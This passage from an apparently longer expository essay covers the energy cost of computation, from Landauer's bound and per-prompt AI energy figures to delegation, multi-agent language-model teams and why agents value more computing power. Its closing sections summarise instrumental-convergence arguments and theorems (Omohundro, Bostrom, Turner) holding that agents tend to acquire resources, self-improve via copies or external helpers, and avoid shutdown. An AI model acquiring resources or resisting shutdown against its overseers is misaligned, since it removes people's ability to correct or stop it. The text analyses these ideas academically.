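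The bound applies to averages, and the heat in a single run fluctuates. According to *Memory erasure in small systems* (2008), a run can erase a bit completely while releasing less than kT ln 2 of heat. The average work can also be below kT ln 2 if the two valleys differ in size, as in an experiment that the review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) discusses. A bead that ends up in the larger valley has more possible positions, which makes up for part of the lost entropy.

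These experiments count only the heat from the bead. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) explicitly leaves out the computer, the camera and the lighting, which must have used vastly more energy than the 10⁻²¹ joules at issue.

### Why speed takes energy

Bérut's bead reached the bound only when it had plenty of time. *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) gives the least energy for erasing a bit in time τ, as several experiments suggest it, as

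kT ln 2 + C/τ

where C depends on the device. Erasing ten times as fast therefore multiplies the extra energy by ten.

Delay also harms an agent whose environment changes while it computes. Suppose each second of delay does as much harm as losing c joules. If erasing in time τ releases C/τ joules of heat above the Landauer bound, the agent's total loss above the bound is C/τ + cτ. This is smallest at τ = √(C/c), where the extra heat and the delay do equal harm. If delay became four times as harmful, the agent should erase in half the time and accept twice the extra heat.

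The formula describes well-controlled laboratory devices. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) reports that in ordinary memory chips, heat rises in proportion to the duration of the operation, presumably because current flows through the cell the whole time. Slowing such a chip down would therefore waste energy.

### The thermodynamics of whole computers

Stochastic thermodynamics extends the theory of heat to small systems that fluctuate and change quickly. In 2019, Wolpert, who proved the limit on inference devices, reviewed its application to computing. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) cites later work by him and his co-authors on logic circuits, finite automata and Turing machines. *Strengthened second law for periodic processes* (2026) cites his 2026 paper on the entropy that a system running a computer program must produce.

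One quantity in this work is the mismatch cost, the extra heat a device produces when the statistics of its data differ from those it suits best. Suppose a bit is 1 nine times in ten. Its entropy is 0.47 times that of a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, so an ideal reset for such bits would produce 0.47 × kT ln 2 of heat on average. A reset suited to equally likely values produces the full kT ln 2 whatever the data, so 0.53 × kT ln 2 is wasted. If the machine's earlier steps already determine the bit's value, all of the heat is wasted, which is Bennett's point about ordinary programs. Some mismatch is hard to avoid because a processor repeats the same physical cycle while the statistics of its data change from step to step.

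### The energy of one answer

The newest official figure with a detailed method comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the machines that run the Gemini assistant and found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules). The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle machines on standby 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02. TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, which still used the figure in 2026, notes that no independent third party has verified the data. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) compares the figure with 0.31 watt-hours from Microsoft Research for a median prompt and 0.34 from OpenAI for an average one. OpenAI didn't explain what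 its figure includes.

At kT ln 2 per bit, 864 joules would be enough to erase 3 × 10²³ bits. The computation behind an answer discards far fewer. Google hasn't published the size of the model, but suppose it writes 500 tokens and uses 100 billion parameters for each, an estimate that Elsworth and colleagues cite for OpenAI's GPT-4o. With one multiplication and one addition per parameter, that makes 10¹⁴ operations. Even if each operation discarded 1,000 bits inside the chip, the total would be 10¹⁷ bits, which would take at least 0.0003 joules to erase. The machines used about three million times as much. The energy for the median prompt had also fallen 33-fold in a year, mainly through better models, so the present figure depends much more on engineering than on physical limits.

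Elsworth and colleagues report a median energy per prompt, which doesn't show how much energy a long deliberation uses. They calculate the average energy per prompt for each model, rank the models by that average, and report the figure for the model that serves the middle prompt. They avoid the mean because a few prompts with very long answers would dominate it. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) collects measurements of several models. The table converts these measurements and Google's figure into equivalent numbers of bit erasures at room temperature.

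| Model and type of answer | Watt-hours | Joules | Bit erasures at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B, ordinary answer | 0.05 | 180 | 6 × 10²² |
| Llama 3.1 405B, ordinary answer | 0.21 | 756 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Gemini, median text prompt | 0.24 | 864 | 3 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek V3, long queries averaging 8,968 tokens | 9.30 | 33,480 | 1 × 10²⁵ |

The highest figure is 186 times the lowest. The Llama and DeepSeek figures come from a benchmark that counts only the energy used by graphics processors. Google's total is 1.72 times the energy used by its AI chips, and applying the same ratio would raise the DeepSeek figure to 16 watt-hours.

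The models in the table also differ in size, so longer reasoning does not account for the whole range. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters running on a home computer used 98.6 joules per prompt, while a model with 4 billion, running in its thinking mode, used 3,590, or 36 times as much. The thinking model wrote 3.8 times as many tokens (about 1,970 versus about 515) and used 9.5 times as much energy per token.

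### A decision theory modelled on thermodynamics

Ortega and Braun use the physics of the molecule in a box as the starting point for a theory of choice. Their agent has a default p₀, which gives the probability that it would choose each option x without thinking. Thinking changes these probabilities to p, and the best p maximises

Σₓ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σₓ p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x))

The left-hand sum is the expected utility. The right-hand sum is the information distance between p and p₀, which is zero if the agent keeps its default and grows as p moves away from p₀. The factor 1/β corresponds to temperature in physics and sets how much utility the agent gives up per unit of distance. The solution multiplies each default probability by e^(βU(x)) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

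Suppose that in a certain position a chess player recaptures out of habit eight times in ten and sacrifices a piece the other two. The sacrifice is worth 1 and the recapture 0.

| β | Probability of the sacrifice | Expected utility | Information cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 2.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Infinite | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

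With β = 1.39, e^β is 4, so the odds of the sacrifice rise from 1:4 to 1:1. If this player always chose the sacrifice, the information cost would be 1.16, more than the move is worth. With infinite β, the information cost is zero and the theory reduces to maximising expected utility.

Ortega and Braun also interpret β as an amount of search. A player who looks at three moves drawn at random from her habits, and plays the best one, finds the sacrifice with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. With seven draws the probability is 0.79. She searches until her time runs out, so she needs no theory of her own limits, and only an observer describes her with β. This is their answer to the regress of deciding how to decide.

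In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), Ortega and Braun also argue for treating the cost as physical, because any real decision-maker is a physical system and changing the state of a physical system takes work. But they derive the formula without using heat. They assume that the cost of moving to a new state of information depends only on its probability, that costs add up over successive steps, and that less probable states cost more. Only a logarithm satisfies all three assumptions. They allow the cost to be in dollars, time or any other scale of effort, and they give a molecule, a coin, a door and a train separate factors for converting information into work.

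On real machines, the information cost can differ greatly from the energy used. In the row with β = 1.39, the information distance is 0.22, which at room temperature corresponds to about 10⁻²¹ joules. A program that searches a million positions and then returns its default move has an information distance of zero but still uses electricity. A model may answer "yes" at once or after 9,000 tokens of reasoning, and its distance from the default can be the same in both cases, although the second uses far more energy. The information cost is therefore better understood as a model of search effort that shares its mathematics with thermodynamics. Ortega and Braun leave it to future work to relate their cost to the time and memory that algorithms need.

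### Heat, wear and busy machines

Removing the heat that computing produces takes more energy. Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, puts the overhead for cooling and power distribution at 0.09 watts per watt of computing in Google's data centres, against an industry average of 0.54. At the industry average, the 0.24 watt-hour answer would use about 0.34 watt-hours. Where cooling is poor, as in a phone, the processor slows down to avoid overheating, so a long deliberation over one decision can leave less computing power for the next.

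Thinking also uses up hardware, and making that hardware produces emissions. Elsworth and colleagues divide these emissions among the prompts the hardware serves. Together with a small amount of direct emissions, they come to 0.010 grams of carbon dioxide for the median prompt, compared with 0.023 grams from electricity.

While a machine thinks about one problem, it may be unable to work on another. In the home-computer measurements, the small model took 1.6 seconds per prompt and the thinking model took 29. If a new prompt arrives every ten seconds and the machine handles one at a time, the small model keeps up, but the thinking model finishes only about two prompts a minute while six arrive, so its queue keeps growing. The time spent thinking about each prompt then delays every prompt behind it. Calculating the value of thinking for a single prompt would miss this delay.

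### What a pause gives away

A chess player or a seller can learn something from an opponent's or buyer's long pause. People take longer to choose when the options seem nearly equal to them. In *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2023) had buyers and sellers bargain in two stages. The further an offered price lay below what the item was worth to a buyer, the more slowly the buyer rejected it. A seller who sees the delay can therefore estimate that worth. Buyers disguised their timing under some conditions but not others.

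*Response Times in Bargaining* (Konovalov, 2019) describes an earlier version of the experiment, with 66 participants. In its first part, sellers couldn't see how long buyers took, and every decision had a fixed length of 11 seconds. The effect also appears on eBay, where buyers and sellers take hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones, according to *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (2025).

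A buyer's pause can lead a seller to charge her more. Suppose an item is worth either 50 or 80 to a buyer, with equal probability, and she has just rejected a price of 70. The seller can name one last price, and she will accept anything up to what the item is worth to her. If he can't see how long she takes to respond, he should ask 50, which always sells, because asking 80 earns only 40 on average. If he can see it, and knows that buyers who value the item at 80 hesitate and the others don't, he asks hesitant buyers for 80. Such a buyer loses the 30 points she would have gained at a price of 50. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, because her thinking changed the seller's offer.

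The signal can be imperfect, but it must be good enough to change the seller's choice. Asking 80 is better only if the probability that the item is worth 80 to her exceeds 50/80, or 62.5 per cent. If her hesitation raises that probability from 50 to 60 per cent, he still asks 50, so hesitating does not raise the price.

Software has the same problem. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong one. The check takes slightly longer the more letters it matches before stopping, so an attacker who can time it precisely needs at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of about 200 billion. Programmers prevent this by making the check take the same time for every guess, much as the 11-second rule hid the buyers' speed.

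### When the side effects change the decision

Electricity seldom matters for a single answer. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, using 9.30 watt-hours instead of 0.21 costs about 0.09 cents more. If a right answer is worth a dollar, the longer reasoning is worth its extra electricity if it raises the chance of a right answer by at least a tenth of a percentage point. The delay and the use of the machine will usually matter more.

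The same difference matters when one rule applies to many answers or when the energy supply is limited. A service that gives a billion answers a day would draw an average of 9 megawatts at 0.21 watt-hours per answer and 390 megawatts at 9.30. A 60 watt-hour battery would power about 2,200 answers from the small home-computer model but only 60 from the thinking one, counting the graphics processor alone. A robot with that battery might sensibly save its thinking mode for a few decisions.

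A theory can leave out any effect that is the same for every way of thinking under consideration, however large it is. For example, it can ignore the power used by idle machines on standby if they draw the same amount whichever answer the model gives. It can also leave out effects too small to change how the ways of thinking rank, as heat usually is for a program that picks chess moves. But if a program controls the cooling of the room that houses its computer, the heat from an hour of planning is part of the problem it has to solve.

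## Handing computation to tools, other computers and subagents

A program whose planning heats its computer room could run the planning on a computer in another building instead. A Cartesian formalism treats a calculation the agent does itself as taking no time and having no effect on the environment, but if another computer does the same calculation, the request is an action, the answer is an observation, and at least one time step passes between them.

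AIXI gains nothing from asking an outside calculator that it is sure works, because its own computation takes no time. Suppose AIXI could ask one for the smallest prime factor of N = 2⁶⁷ − 1, and the calculator works correctly in every hypothesis that still fits its observations. AIXI already has the answer, 193,707,721, before it asks. The reply would rule out no hypotheses, and asking would use up a cycle in which AIXI could have earned a reward. Asking is worthwhile only while AIXI is unsure whether the calculator works, and then it learns about the calculator, not N.

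The calculator is useful to an agent that has a fixed number of steps per cycle. Suppose the agent can carry out 1,000 steps per cycle and needs a calculation that takes a million. Doing the calculation itself would use all its steps for 1,000 cycles. If it sends the calculation to an outside machine that is no faster, it needs perhaps one cycle to send the request and another to read the answer. The answer arrives slightly later, but the agent can use its own steps for other work while it waits.

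For an embedded agent, the calculation takes time on either machine, so it only has to compare two physical processes.

### When to hand over a calculation

Suppose the agent needs s seconds to do a task itself. If it delegates the task, it needs d seconds to describe it, waits w seconds, and then needs r seconds to read and check the answer. Doing the task itself keeps the agent busy for s seconds. Delegating keeps it busy for only d + r seconds, but the answer is ready after d + w + r. Let v be the value of a second of the agent's time for other work, c the loss for each second that the answer is delayed, and p the price of the helper's computing. The gain from delegating is then

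G = v(s − d − r) + c(s − d − w − r) − p

and the agent should delegate if G is positive.

For example, suppose an agent writing a letter needs a total from a long spreadsheet, which it could find itself in 60 seconds. A helper would take 40 seconds, and the agent would spend another 10 describing the task, 5 reading the answer and 10 checking it. Let v be 1 point, c 2 points and p zero. Delegating saves 35 seconds of the agent's time, which gains 35 points, and delays the answer by 5 seconds, which loses 10, so the net gain is 25 points. If the agent has nothing else to do while it waits, v is zero and delegating loses 10 points.

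Now suppose the helper is wrong one time in ten, the check always finds the error, and the agent then does the task itself. Redoing the task adds 6 seconds on average, which reduces the gain from 25 points to 7. Without the check, the gain would be 55 points minus a tenth of the loss from using a wrong total, so the check is worthwhile if that loss is more than 480 points.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If a helper returns two factors of N, the agent only has to multiply them, but if it returns "prime" without a proof, the agent has to run its own primality test.

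### Turning pieces on the screen

People also use objects around them to save mental work. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994) defines an epistemic action as a physical action whose main function is to improve thinking by reducing the memory it needs, the number of steps or the chance of error. For example, partly sorting nuts and bolts before assembling a machine is an epistemic action because it shortens later searches.

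Kirsh and Maglio studied Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts falling pieces of different shapes to fill rows. Players could turn a piece 90 degrees with a keystroke in as little as 100 milliseconds, plus perhaps 200 to select the key. Kirsh and Maglio estimated that turning it in the head took 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. At the game's fastest speed, a piece falls 3 of the screen's 30 rows in 300 milliseconds and 8 to 12 rows during the mental turn.

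The estimate for mental rotation comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two pieces had the same shape. Their reaction times presumably include looking at the pieces and pressing a button, so the rotation itself may take less time than estimated.

The pattern of turns is better evidence that players turn pieces to help themselves think. If players decided where to put a piece before touching it, a piece with four orientations would need 1.5 turns on average. Players turned these pieces more often, sometimes before the whole piece had appeared. An early turn shows the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players made more early turns when they couldn't identify the piece from its visible part or its column, which is when a turn gives them the most information.

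A player may also shift a piece to the left and then back. This leaves the board unchanged, so a planner that tracks only the board would count both moves as wasted. Kirsh and Maglio therefore want planners to include the player's knowledge in the state, as Hay and colleagues' metalevel process does for computations.

Maglio, Wenger and Copeland's *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs* discusses the idea that extra turns prime the player's memory, which would leave less to work out mentally. Later studies conflict on whether players make more or fewer extra turns as they improve.

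### The limit on parallel helpers

Several helpers can work at the same time, but some parts of a task may have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, from 1967, limits the gain. If a fraction f of the work has to be done in sequence and N workers share the rest perfectly, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/N)

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 minutes, and 20 of those minutes go on planning and combining the results, which only one worker can do, so f is 0.2. Four workers finish 2.5 times as fast as one, 16 finish 4 times as fast, and 100 finish 4.8 times as fast. The speedup always stays below 5, because the job takes more than 20 minutes however many workers share it. *High performance computing and numerical modelling* (2014) notes that speeding a program up a hundredfold requires an extremely small sequential part, which by the formula means below 1 per cent.

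For some problems, nearly all the work is sequential. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives cellular automata such as the Game of Life as an example. In general, a helper can't start on tick 1,000 until someone has worked out tick 999.

Coordination reduces the gain further. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) multiplies the number of workers, N, by an efficiency E below 1, because agents that coordinate in ordinary language misunderstand each other more than machines that exchange exact codes. With E = 0.5, the 16 workers finish 3.3 times as fast as one instead of 4. If E halved each time the team doubled in size, adding workers would not speed up the work.

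In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), the sequential part is human judgement, so more AI agents don't speed up work that is mostly new. The evidence is simulations of the paper's own model, which show what follows from its assumptions but can't confirm them. The paper also mentions getting round the limit by giving the helpers more routine work instead of finishing the same job sooner. In the 100-minute job, 16 helpers could do 1,280 minutes of routine work in the time one worker would take to do 80.

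### Teams of language models

A subagent is an agent that another agent launches to do part of its task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five language-model agents. Each team had twenty programming subtasks, and the experimenters varied how many depended on each other.

When the experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance and most were independent, five agents could finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one under Amdahl's law. The typical speed-up across the teams was about 2.2. When most subtasks depended on each other, teams finished only 1.13 times as fast on average and used 5.8 times as many tokens.

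Teams that divided the work among themselves did worse than teams whose work the experimenters assigned. Their median speed-up was 0.88, so they were slower than a single agent, and their median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 for the assigned teams. Agents overwrote each other's files or started on a subtask before finishing the one it depended on.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans the research, starts subagents that search the web in parallel, and combines what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. Running three to five subagents at once, each using several tools at once, cut research time by up to 90 per cent on complex questions. If parallel work alone explains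 a 90 per cent cut, at most a tenth of the original time went to steps that had to run one after another.

Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent, and some of its advantage over a single agent probably comes from this extra computation. In Anthropic's analysis of another web research test, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the differences in performance.

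Describing the tasks was also difficult. When the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic's engineers then told the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, suitable tools and clear limits, which makes d in the formula larger.

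In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of agent team with a single agent in 260 configurations of models, tasks and team types. They gave teams and single agents the same total computation budget so that teams would not have the advantage of extra computation. Teams ranged from 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis to 70 per cent worse on a planning game, and were 0.3 per cent worse on average.

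In the financial tasks, separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. In the planning game, a single agent could make a wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting it. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Better models may coordinate better, but they would still have to carry out the three steps in order.

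### Waiting for helpers

Anthropic's lead agent waited for every subagent in a set to finish before continuing. Suppose five subagents take 2, 3, 3, 4 and 20 minutes. The lead agent is idle for 20 minutes, even if the first four answers are enough, and it can't tell the slow subagent to stop. In a real-time environment, it takes null actions for those 20 minutes, and v in the formula for G is zero.

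An asynchronous system lets the lead agent keep working and read each answer when it arrives. In the example, it could finish after 4 minutes and cancel the fifth subagent. Anthropic expected this to be worthwhile for longer tasks, but warned that combining results, keeping the agents' information consistent and stopping errors from spreading would be harder. For example, the lead agent may have written half a report from the first four answers when the fifth arrives and contradicts them.

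Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how much longer the slowest agent took than the average one in each round. The median gap was 2.64 seconds when agents were assigned subtasks and 1.42 seconds when they chose their own, because a fast agent could take over work that a slow one hadn't started. Letting agents choose reduced waiting but caused more conflicts. Large computing systems also reduce waiting by starting a second copy of a slow task and using whichever copy finishes first.

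### Models that call themselves

An agent can also hand off reading to a helper. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) keeps a long input in a programming environment and at first shows the model only facts such as the input's length and opening words. The model then writes code that searches the input, cuts it into pieces and calls a language model on them. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, with a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, answering the calls.

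| Task | Length of input in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With code only | With code and model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Questions about a program's code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Labelling and counting all entries | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Comparing pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

The 1,000 documents don't fit into GPT-5's input, so GPT-5 on its own scores zero. Code accounts for nearly all of the full method's gain on this task, because a program can find the few relevant passages. The task of labelling every entry requires understanding each one, and code by itself lowered the score. On the 1,000 documents, the full method cost $0.99 per question on average, while reading the whole input with the smaller model would have cost $1.50 to $2.75.

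The method may not save time, since every model call in the experiment had to finish before the next began. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the model reads only the top text in a stack. When it has solved the subproblem in that text, it adds only the answer to the text below. This keeps each text short, but when the model returns to the earlier text, it can't see how it reached the answer.

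Letting subagents call further subagents had mixed results. GPT-5's score for comparing pairs rose from 58 to 76 when the calls could go three levels deep. Qwen3-Coder scored 66 on the questions about code without any model calls, 56 with one level and 44 with three. Zhang and colleagues explain that Qwen3-Coder often makes errors in its code, and each level adds more chances for them. On a set of reasoning problems, GPT-5.2's overall score rose from 38.7 to 50.6 with one level of calls, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6. Hints on how to divide the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0.

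*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the tests with other models. When DeepSeek v3.2 read a long text directly, it found a hidden phrase every time, in 3.6 seconds on average. Its success rate fell to 85 per cent with one level of calls and 70 per cent with two, while the average time rose to 89.3 and 344.5 seconds. Wang ran each test once on 20 questions, so each fall in accuracy is only three questions, but the increase in time is too large to be chance.

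On the counting task, one level of calls raised DeepSeek's score from 0 to 42.1. However, Wang found that the model had already worked out answers without calls but had written them in the wrong format, so much of the gain may come from formatting. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 by reading the text directly and fell to 60.0 with one level of calls.

### What checking costs

Kim and colleagues estimated that teams multiplied the errors in their agents' working by 17.2 without any checking, and by 4.4 when a lead agent checked the results before combining them. These factors can't refer to wrong final answers, because a single agent already failed about 65 per cent of the financial tasks. Teams did better than a single agent on the financial tasks, by 57 per cent without checking and by 80.8 per cent with a lead agent checking.

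Compared with a single agent's work, coordination added 58 per cent in the unchecked teams and 285 per cent in the teams with a lead agent. Under a fixed budget, this leaves less computation for the task. On a set of command-line tasks, the unchecked teams did 1.7 per cent better than a single agent and the checked teams did 19.2 per cent worse, though each configuration ran only 20 tasks.

Code can do some checks without a model. Wang asked DeepSeek for the "magic numbers" hidden in a text. After 260 seconds, with two levels of calls, it returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. A line of code that searched the text for these numbers could have shown almost immediately that they weren't the hidden ones.

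## Why more computing power is worth having

An agent that often sends calculations to other machines might do better with a faster processor of its own. Renting a helper speeds up one task, whereas a new processor speeds up every decision the agent makes afterwards. Some writers on artificial intelligence conclude that agents with very different goals would all try to get more computing power. Their argument needs three premises:

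1. An agent's results depend on how much it can compute before it acts.
2. The agent's model of the world represents this dependence.
3. Some of the agent's possible actions change how much it can compute.

If all three hold, an agent that ranks actions by their expected results will value actions that give it more computing power, for almost any goal. The exceptions are goals the agent can achieve without working out how. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent that earns the highest possible reward by pressing a lever would not make better choices with a faster processor.

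### What a faster processor is worth

Russell and Subramanian's three rules show how valuable a faster processor can be. The rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. A processor twice as fast cuts the running times to 1, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. The slowest rule then finishes before the deadline with probability 0.65, so running it alone is worth 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455.

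| Program | Original processor | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of quality 0.2 alone | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Rule of quality 0.5 alone | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Rule of quality 0.7 alone | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| All three in order | 0.25 | 0.435 |

With the new processor, no program beats the rule of quality 0.7, which used to be worse than the rule of quality 0.5. The best value per decision rises from 0.25 to 0.455, a gain of 0.205. An agent that bought the processor but kept its old rule of quality 0.5 would gain only 0.125, so the other 0.08 comes from changing the program to suit the new machine.

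Suppose the agent still has n decisions to make and the processor has a price of P, in the same units as quality. Buying it gives 0.455n − P, and keeping the old one gives 0.25n. So the agent should buy if

P < 0.205n

For 100 decisions, the agent should pay up to 20.5. If fetching the processor makes it miss m of its n decisions, the condition becomes P < 0.205n − 0.455m. With ten missed decisions, even a free processor is worth fetching only if n is at least 23.

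These figures depend on the deadline. If it always came at 8 seconds, the best rule would already finish in time and a faster processor would add nothing. If it always came at 6 seconds, doubling the speed would raise the value from 0.5 to 0.7, and any further increase in speed would not raise it more.

### Why a Cartesian agent sees no reason to buy

The premise about the agent's model fails for a Cartesian agent, whose model treats deliberation as taking no time. Suppose such an agent runs on the original processor, and the best action in each decision is worth 0.7. It expects to find that action on either machine, so it expects 0.7n if it keeps the old processor and 0.7n − P if it buys the new one. For 100 decisions and a price of 5, it expects to lose 5 by buying, when it would really gain 15.5. It would never buy a processor to think faster, though it might buy one to resell.

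Hibbard expects that agents that account for their own resource limits will try to increase their resources. His *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests that an agent's model of its environment should include the agent's own implementation, so that it can work out the effects of changing that implementation.

An agent can also learn to value an upgrade without modelling why it helps. Suppose it bought the processor in some training runs and not in others, and recorded the average reward that followed each choice. The average would be higher after buying because its later decisions were better. The agent would then tend to buy, even if nothing in its program connected processors with thinking. But it would have learned this only for purchases like the ones it had tried, so it couldn't work out the value of a new kind of machine.

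### Goals that serve other goals

An instrumental goal is a goal that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He calls these tendencies drives because they appear unless a designer explicitly counteracts them. He also lists a tendency to model their own operation, so in effect he expects advanced agents to develop the kind of model that Cartesian agents lack.

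Omohundro (2008) expects that a system designed with a "revulsion" against one kind of self-improvement, such as changing its own machine code, would get the same benefits in other ways, perhaps by building an improved copy of itself or by putting new algorithms into external "assistants" that it calls as needed. By the same reasoning, an agent forbidden to buy processors would still have a reason to rent them.

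*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the general claim as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples include better reasoning, more efficient algorithms that run faster on the same hardware, and more computers, which would let an agent run faster or for longer. He also says that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence. The need for intelligence can also fall over time, as with the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a rock to settle on and then digests part of its own brain.

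Omohundro and Bostrom make their argument in words, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turn part of it into theorems in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the world into regions. The agent's resources determine which actions it can take in each region, and its total utility is the sum of the utilities of each region's final state. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region but can collect at least as many resources there as it uses to get them. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every best strategy includes collecting resources in that region. If the agent cares slightly about the region, the result still holds as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than anything it could lose there.

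The theorems cover a processor only if owning it makes new actions available. The agent always takes the best feasible strategy, however long a real machine would need to find it, so faster thinking has no value in the model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this and suggest that a version with bounded agents might reveal incentives to acquire computing power. They also sketch a workaround in which the agent's actions have an effect only once every hundred turns unless it acquires certain resources. With 1,000 turns left, such an agent has ten effective actions, but if it uses the first to get a resource that lets it act every ten turns, it can act about ninety more times. They call this kind of solution somewhat ad hoc and would prefer a model in which the agent is part of its environment.

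Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use Markov decision processes. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and γ is the factor by which each later reward counts for less. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Suppose every state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If it can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

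Shuffling which states receive which rewards turns any reward function into many different versions. Under certain symmetries in the environment, at least as many of these versions favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the other action. For agents that maximise their average reward in the long run, this usually means avoiding shutdown, because a shut-down agent has only one state left. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the result for one small environment, where avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the shuffled versions.

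V\*(s) is the value of the best policy, whether or not the agent could find it, so two states that differ only in the speed of the agent's processor have the same power. Turner and colleagues leave suboptimal policies and the translation to learned, real-world policies to future work. Neither formal model includes the time the agent takes to think, and the claim that agents will want computing power for thinking still rests on verbal arguments and on calculations like the one with three rules. Omohundro later turned to the subject. According to its summary, his talk *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* was to describe the effects of bounded computational power and a chess robot that develops the same drives.

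### Diminishing returns

In the three-rule example, once the processor is at least 1.2 times as fast as the original, the best program is worth

V(k) = 0.7 − 0.49/k

where k is the speed relative to the original. Doubling the speed again, to four times the original, adds 0.12 per decision, and the next doubling adds only 0.06. The value never exceeds 0.7, because no rule is better than that.

If each unit of speed costs c, an agent facing n decisions should choose the speed k that maximises n(0.7 − 0.49/k) − ck, which is k = 0.7√(n/c). With 100 decisions and c = 1, the best processor is seven times as fast as the original. Quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles the best speed. So even if all the premises hold, the agent may want only a modest upgrade.

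Bostrom replies that better technology will keep lowering the price of resources, so acquiring more may stay worthwhile even with steeply diminishing returns. The formula partly supports this, since the best speed rises tenfold if c falls to a hundredth of its old value. He also gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to keep checking the count, as long as nothing else had a higher expected utility.

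This depends on each check reducing utility by almost nothing. Suppose the chance that something went wrong is one in a thousand, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance. If success is worth 1 and each check subtracts a millionth, the fourth check is not worth doing.

### Delay and short horizons

An agent that cares mainly about the near future has less reason to get a faster processor, because the benefit comes later. Suppose an agent gives each decision 0.9 times the weight of the one before, and fetching a free processor would make it miss ten decisions. If it stays where it is, it gets 0.25 per decision, for a weighted total of 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5. If it fetches the processor, it gets 0.455 per decision after the first ten, for a total of 0.9¹⁰ × 0.455/(1 − 0.9), or about 1.6, so it should stay. With a weight of 0.99, the totals are 25 for staying and about 41 for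 going. Fetching the processor becomes the better choice above a weight of about 0.94.

Other agents can also reduce the value of computing power. Bostrom notes that if an agent starts late, its competitors may already hold the available resources. In Neyman's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where limited memory makes cooperation possible, both players could be worse off if both increased their memory enough.

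### Counting goals

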